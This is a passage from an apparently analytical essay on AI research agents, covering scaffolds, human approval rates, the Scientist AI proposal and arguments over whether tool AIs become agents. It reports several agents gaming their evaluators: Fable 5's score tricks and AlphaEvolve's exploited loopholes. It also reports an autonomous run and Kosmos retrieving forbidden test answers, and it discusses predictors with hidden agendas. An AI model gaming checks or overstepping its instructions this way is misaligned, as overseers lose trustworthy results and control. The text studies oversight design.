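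Fable 5 apparently distinguished its real improvements from the tricks, since its notes called the real ones "genuine" and kept them separate, although it seemed to regard moving the data preparation as fair. In its best attempt, Fable 5 declared its work complete with half its tokens unused. The scaffold automatically told it to keep improving the score until the budget ran out, and in its next message it came up with the idea of cooling the chip. A similar instruction had stopped GPT-5.6 Sol from leaving its budget unused, but such an instruction can also push an agent towards bad ideas when it has run out of good ones.

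A system can exploit flaws in its evaluator even if no model in it has a high score as its goal. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit loopholes in its evaluators, even though the lasting goal was in the code. For example, an evaluator meant to confirm that a function is never negative may check it only at certain points, so a function that dips below zero between those points will pass. Even if only one proposal in 200 exploits such a gap, a run of 1,000 proposals will almost certainly include at least one that does.

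If a solution that cheats scores better than an honest one, the code will keep it and build on it. Moving the goal out of the model makes the goal easier to inspect, but the whole system still optimizes for whatever the evaluator measures.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant gaming of this kind in their logs. The agents had to satisfy AI reviewers, and adding caveats was not enough to do that, but there was no single score to raise. An agent may therefore work hard on the wrong thing when it has a precise score, and stop too soon when it doesn't.

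### When an outside goal is enough

Making a forecast, searching the literature, proposing a single hypothesis or interpreting one result requires a goal only until that task is done. When one experiment leads to another, the goal has to last longer, because someone has to judge whether the next experiment still bears on the original question and whether to give up on an approach.

The goal can be kept entirely outside the model if a program can test whether an answer is good. AlphaEvolve did this with Gemini 2.0 models, which are weak by current standards, and its stored goal could not fade over thousands of calls. This works for much machine-learning research, since a lower loss or a faster run is easy to measure. Someone still has to check for loopholes, as the researchers did in the CIFAR contest when they audited Fable 5's changes and ran its cleaned-up program 200 times.

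For an open question such as why warmup helps, a goal held outside the agent can only partly replace the agent's own. Code can enforce a budget, a page limit or a minimum number of repeated runs, but it can't easily check whether a paper still answers the question. A person could check this occasionally with little effort. Someone who looked at the TabPFN project after 14 hours could have told the agent to look for another approach.

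A scaffold might do the same by acting on its reviewer's verdicts. For example, after three rejections it could discard the draft and give the question and the findings to a fresh agent. But the reviewer would have to be able to tell a good paper from a bad one. In Kirgis and colleagues' main runs, the reviewer that saw only the finished paper rejected every draft. Both final papers were bad, so nobody can tell whether it would have accepted a good one.

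## Joining the stages into a loop

When a scaffold acts on a reviewer's verdict, passes the findings to a fresh model and starts another attempt, it is running a project, even if each model in it answers only one question. So connecting parts that are not agents can produce a system that is an agent. The character of that system depends largely on who or what decides the next step after each round.

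### Turning a predictor into an agent

Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent, on purpose or by accident. The user asks what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, adds the resulting observations to the next question, and repeats.

Suppose the goal is to get the lowest loss from a training script in 100 runs. A scaffold could go through these steps:

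1. It writes a question that contains the goal, the script and the results so far, and lists some possible edits.
2. The Predictor gives the probability that a researcher with this goal would try each edit next, and the scaffold picks the most probable one.
3. The scaffold makes the edit and starts the run.
4. It adds the score to the log and returns to step 1.

The scaffold can ask the Predictor how likely each edit is to beat the best score so far, without mentioning a researcher, and then pick the edit with the highest probability. Say there has been one run, and the Predictor gives 35% for a longer warmup, 20% for a higher peak rate and 50% for running the same script again with a new random seed. All three forecasts may be honest and accurate, but the scaffold will choose the new seed, which doesn't improve the training method. Both the preference for a low score and the pointless rerun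 come from the line of code that picks the highest probability.

The finished loop has every part of research agency. The Predictor supplies the intelligence, the question and the rule for picking an edit set the goal, the log provides the memory, and the scaffold's permission to change and run code provides the affordances. Bengio and colleagues call something agentic if it can make choices in all three of their senses, so the loop counts as an agent, though a weak one if it can only edit one file. The Predictor itself hasn't changed, and it would answer just as accurately if asked how to make the loss worse.

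Removing any of these parts breaks the loop. Without the rule, the scaffold has forecasts but no way to choose between them. Without permission to run code, it can only print suggestions. Without the log, it sends the Predictor the same query every time and always gets the same answer, so the loop runs one experiment 100 times.

A person can also take the scaffold's place. Someone who asks the model every morning what to try next, and always does what it suggests, has built a slower version of the same loop. This is one way the conversion could happen by accident.

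Bengio and colleagues suggest that a Scientist AI turned into an agent, with guardrails, could be a good starting point for building safer agents. They want any guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it checks, which is easy to arrange if both use the same Predictor. But a guardrail against harm wouldn't stop the scaffold from wasting runs on new seeds, because those runs are harmless.

### A person decides each round

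*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a scientist chooses a hypothesis for each round and AI agents test it. A model first proposes several hypotheses, and the scientist picks one, edits it or writes a different one. A "director" model can then send up to a set number of requests, usually 10 or 25, to other agents that write code or search the web. At the end of the round, the system clears the director's conversation and keeps only a report of the findings and the documented code. The scientist supplies a new goal for each round, and these files serve as the system's memory.

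Queen and colleagues compared a run steered by a scientist with an autonomous one on predicting how mutations change a protein's function, using 217 sets of laboratory measurements. The steered run's predictions had a median rank correlation of 0.551 with the measurements, compared with 0.531 for the autonomous run's, and the steered run did better on 134 of the sets. The scientist had directed the steered run to learn the effects of mutations from the measurements, while the autonomous run combined scores from existing models.

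The scientist's steering may not explain all of the improvement because, as Queen and colleagues acknowledge, the two runs used different models and budgets. The autonomous run used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write its code, while the steered run used the more capable Opus 4.6 for most rounds. In a simpler coding loop with no scientist, the score was 0.505 with Sonnet and 0.530 with Opus. That difference could be due to chance, but it is larger than the difference between the steered and autonomous runs.

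Three longer projects show more clearly what people contributed. An astronomer used the system to find nearby galaxies and estimate their distances. The system trained 190 versions of its model over 16 rounds, and the astronomer chose the direction for 15 of those rounds. Early on, the astronomer had to keep reconsidering whether to focus on identifying nearby galaxies or on measuring distance. An economist repeatedly had to stop the system from making causal claims when the task was to describe the data. In a genetics project, the system treated genes as related because their names began with the same letters, a mistake found only in a later audit. A scoring program could not have made most of these corrections, because they concerned what the project should measure and what it could assume.

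People can only steer well if they know what the agents have done. Queen and colleagues therefore built audit agents that answer questions about the logs and code. In a small test, eight reviewers had an hour each to look for 36 errors planted in a paper that described one of the system's projects. The four with an audit agent found 3.5 on average, while the four who had only the paper and code, and could not use any AI tools, found 0.25. Even with an audit agent, reviewers missed about 90% of the errors, so a scientist who approves the next round may easily overlook a mistake in the last one.

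Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the AI Scientist*, built a system for biology in which a model decides when to ask for human help. In its semi-autonomous mode, the system pauses if, for example, findings contradict each other, the possible next steps point in incompatible directions, or the same evidence supports rival conclusions. By default, it runs for at most 5 cycles in this mode and 20 in its fully autonomous mode. Pausing only when the model sees a need should save the scientist's time, but the system won't pause for a contradiction the model overlooks.

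Weidener and colleagues tested only the part of the system that analyses data, so they did not measure what the pauses add. They also cite a review of 106 experiments, which found that people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combinations did worse on decision-making tasks but better on tasks that involved creating something. If the same is true of research, a scientist may help more by writing a new hypothesis than by choosing one from a list.

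### Code or a model decides

Code can close the loop if a program can score the result, as in autoresearch and AlphaEvolve. But Queen and colleagues point out that most scientific tasks have no such program. For a question with a fixed list of theories, code could instead run the experiment with the highest expected information gain for the resources it uses, and stop when no remaining experiment would be informative enough to justify those resources.

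DiscoveryAgent can also run without a scientist, testing hypotheses that its own model proposes. In this mode it built a program to sort variable stars, whose brightness changes regularly, into seven types. The program averaged 86.2% accuracy across the types, compared with 83.6% for a program based on expert-designed measurements. A model can evidently choose good directions when the task is clear and it can check its progress against a score.

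An autonomous loop can also go wrong without anyone noticing. In the protein project, the autonomous run downloaded the test data, although its instructions prohibited it. Queen and colleagues found the download with an audit agent, restored the project to the end of the fifth round, blocked the source and resumed. They excluded Kosmos from the same comparison because it too had retrieved the answers from the internet. Having a scientist choose the hypotheses might not have prevented the protein run's download, since it happened within a round.

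Deciding when to stop is another weak point. Weidener and colleagues' autonomous mode leaves this decision to the planning model and ends when that model has no more steps to suggest. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had similar freedom and stopped with more than half their model credits unspent.

### What approval costs

Suppose each experiment takes 10 minutes, and a person takes two hours to respond to a request for approval. If the system needs approval after every k experiments, the average time per experiment is

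10 + 120 / k minutes

If every experiment needs approval, each takes 130 minutes, and the system can run 78 in a week of continuous running. If only every fiftieth needs approval, each takes 12.4 minutes on average, and the system can run 813. With no approvals, it could run 1,008.

Speed isn't everything, because an unsupervised system can spend days on a mistake. Weidener and colleagues give the example of an agent with a 1% chance of error at each step, which has a 63% chance of making at least one error in 100 steps. Suppose that each experiment has a 1% chance of sending the project in a wrong direction, that everything from then on is useless, and that the person always notices at the next approval and restores the last good version. In a block of 50 experiments, the expected number of useful ones is

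0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39

| Approval | Experiments in a week | Useful experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Every experiment | 78 | 77 |
| Every fiftieth | 813 | 636 |
| None | 1,008 | 99 |

Constant approval and no approval are almost equally unproductive, while occasional approval is more than six times as productive as either. Even if the system caught nine in ten of its own mistakes, requiring approval for every fiftieth experiment would still yield more useful experiments than requiring none, about 790 compared with 635.

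The calculation optimistically assumes that the person is available day and night and notices every error. In Queen and colleagues' test, the reviewers missed most of the planted errors. But having fewer approvals to make may also lead the person to make each one more carefully. Queen and colleagues report that letting the system work alone between rounds reduced the astronomer's "approval fatigue". In this calculation, approving every fiftieth experiment means about 16 decisions a week instead of 78.

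These numbers apply to fast experiments on a computer. If an experiment takes a month, a two-hour wait adds only 0.3% to it.

### The case for letting systems choose

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that AIs that only give advice will lose out to AIs that act. The idea of a "tool AI" goes back to Holden Karnofsky, whose example was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it but leaves the driving to the user.

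Part of Branwen's argument is economic. Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one step of a process helps only in proportion to the time that step takes. If a person accounts for half the delay in each decision of a trading program, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. In the example where a person approves each experiment, the approvals account for 120 of every 130 minutes, so making the experiments instantaneous would increase output by only 8%. As experiments get faster, people have more reason to stop approving each one.

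People can also make the results worse. In computer-assisted chess, Branwen writes, human players once added a lot by choosing among the moves their programs suggested, but from about 2007 their own mistakes, even misclicks, increasingly decided games. Research may be different, because the astronomer had to do something close to deciding what counts as winning, which chess players never have to do.

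The other part of Branwen's argument, about intelligence, is that a system learns more from the same resources if it can choose what to compute, read and test. For example, suppose training fails whenever the peak learning rate is above some unknown threshold between 0 and 1. A researcher who plans every run in advance needs about 1,000 runs at evenly spaced rates to locate the threshold to within 0.001. One who sees each result before choosing the next rate can start at 0.5 and halve the remaining range each time, which takes ten runs because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

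Branwen also gives a short proof that agents can never be worse than tools, because an agent can always choose not to act and then do as well as a tool. As Branwen notes, this assumes that the agent has had enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, which real agents often haven't had. GPT-4o won fewer medals in machine-learning contests when it used general-purpose scaffolds that gave it more tools, and Scholar QA's fixed pipeline wrote better literature reports than a simple search agent did.

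### Efficiency and necessity

Most of Branwen's evidence supports the claim that a system works faster or better when it can choose, but doesn't show that the system cannot work otherwise. The researcher with 1,000 evenly spaced learning rates, for example, still finds the threshold.

One example comes closer to showing that agency is necessary. Random movements of a robot arm will almost never grip an object, so a system that learns only from a record of random movements may have no successes to learn from. An efficiency gap that large makes the task impossible in practice. But the task needs each result to influence the next attempt, which doesn't mean that the goal has to be in the model.

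Branwen also defines action very broadly, to include attention, by which a neural network gives more weight to some parts of its input than to others. By that standard, the Scientist AI acts too. Bengio and colleagues propose letting it spend more time on hard questions, and its training involves searching for theories worth considering. They also say that reinforcement learning could in principle tune its training settings, because the effects would stay inside the computer. These choices could give the Scientist AI many of the advantages that Branwen describes without giving it goals in the outside world.

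Both sides of the argument cite AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. Branwen points out that it first learned to predict human moves and became superhuman only after playing against itself. Bengio and colleagues use it to argue for world models, since the practice games were generated from the rules of Go. Both readings are right, because AlphaGo benefited from acting, but only in a simulation whose rules its developers already knew. Nobody can write down all the rules of a new material or a disease, so a system studying one also needs real experiments, and a person or an AI system has to choose them.

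A short program can often choose the next experiment. Halving the range of learning rates takes a few lines of code that anyone can check. In Chen and colleagues' simulated greenhouses and data centres, a simple script found almost as many working fixes as GPT-6 Astra. Choosing experiments by information gain also follows an explicit rule, although a model has to supply the probabilities. So even if Branwen is right about efficiency in choosing experiments, the model that supplies the intelligence doesn't need a goal of its own.

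Code is much less able to replace judgement when a project needs a new hypothesis or a different question. Information gain can rank experiments only by what they would reveal about theories already on the list. Ranking experiments this way would not have led the astronomer to reconsider what the project should measure. A scaffold could ask a model to add theories to the list, but then an important choice would depend on reasoning that nobody can audit the way they can audit code. A person could make such choices every fifty experiments or so without much effort.

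### Whether intelligence brings the rest

Some critics of the Scientist AI think the parts of agency can't be kept separate, because a sufficiently intelligent system will also acquire affordances and goals. LawZero disagrees, and its design principle is that understanding of any depth can be separated from preferences about how the world unfolds.

Bengio and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce a goal inside the Predictor, because longer theories get less weight. A hidden agenda that takes ten extra bits to describe would make a theory 1,024 (2¹⁰) times less probable. A network that used some of its limited capacity for scheming would also make worse predictions elsewhere. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio adds that predictors with goals make up an exponentially small share of all possible predictors.

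These arguments are reasonable but not conclusive. The Predictor needs detailed models of people and their goals to predict what they will do, and a theory with a hidden agenda might reuse one of those models and so need very few extra bits. A rare kind of predictor could also become common if training happened to favour it. Bengio and colleagues say that this threat needs more research.

Work on forecasting experiments gives the objection little support so far. MLE-World became good at predicting what programs print, but it still only predicts, and its greater accuracy didn't give it permission to run anything. However, it is a small model with a narrow job, so it is weak evidence about a system that understands people and institutions as well as programs.

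The objection is stronger when someone asks for a plan. The blog post *Tools want to become agents* describes asking a tool AI for the best way to achieve a goal with the available resources. Those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. In the warmup project, a researcher might ask the Scientist AI for the most efficient way to settle the question within a week. An honest answer could be to connect an AI to the training script, let it run experiments day and night, and check on it after every fifty runs. Given the approval figures, that would be good advice, and the system could give it without having a hidden goal.

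The AI would still not have acquired any affordances by itself, because the researcher would have to follow its advice. But the researcher would have a good reason to follow it, and LawZero's guardrail probably wouldn't block the advice, because a plan for testing learning-rate warmup is unlikely to cause the kinds of harm it checks for.
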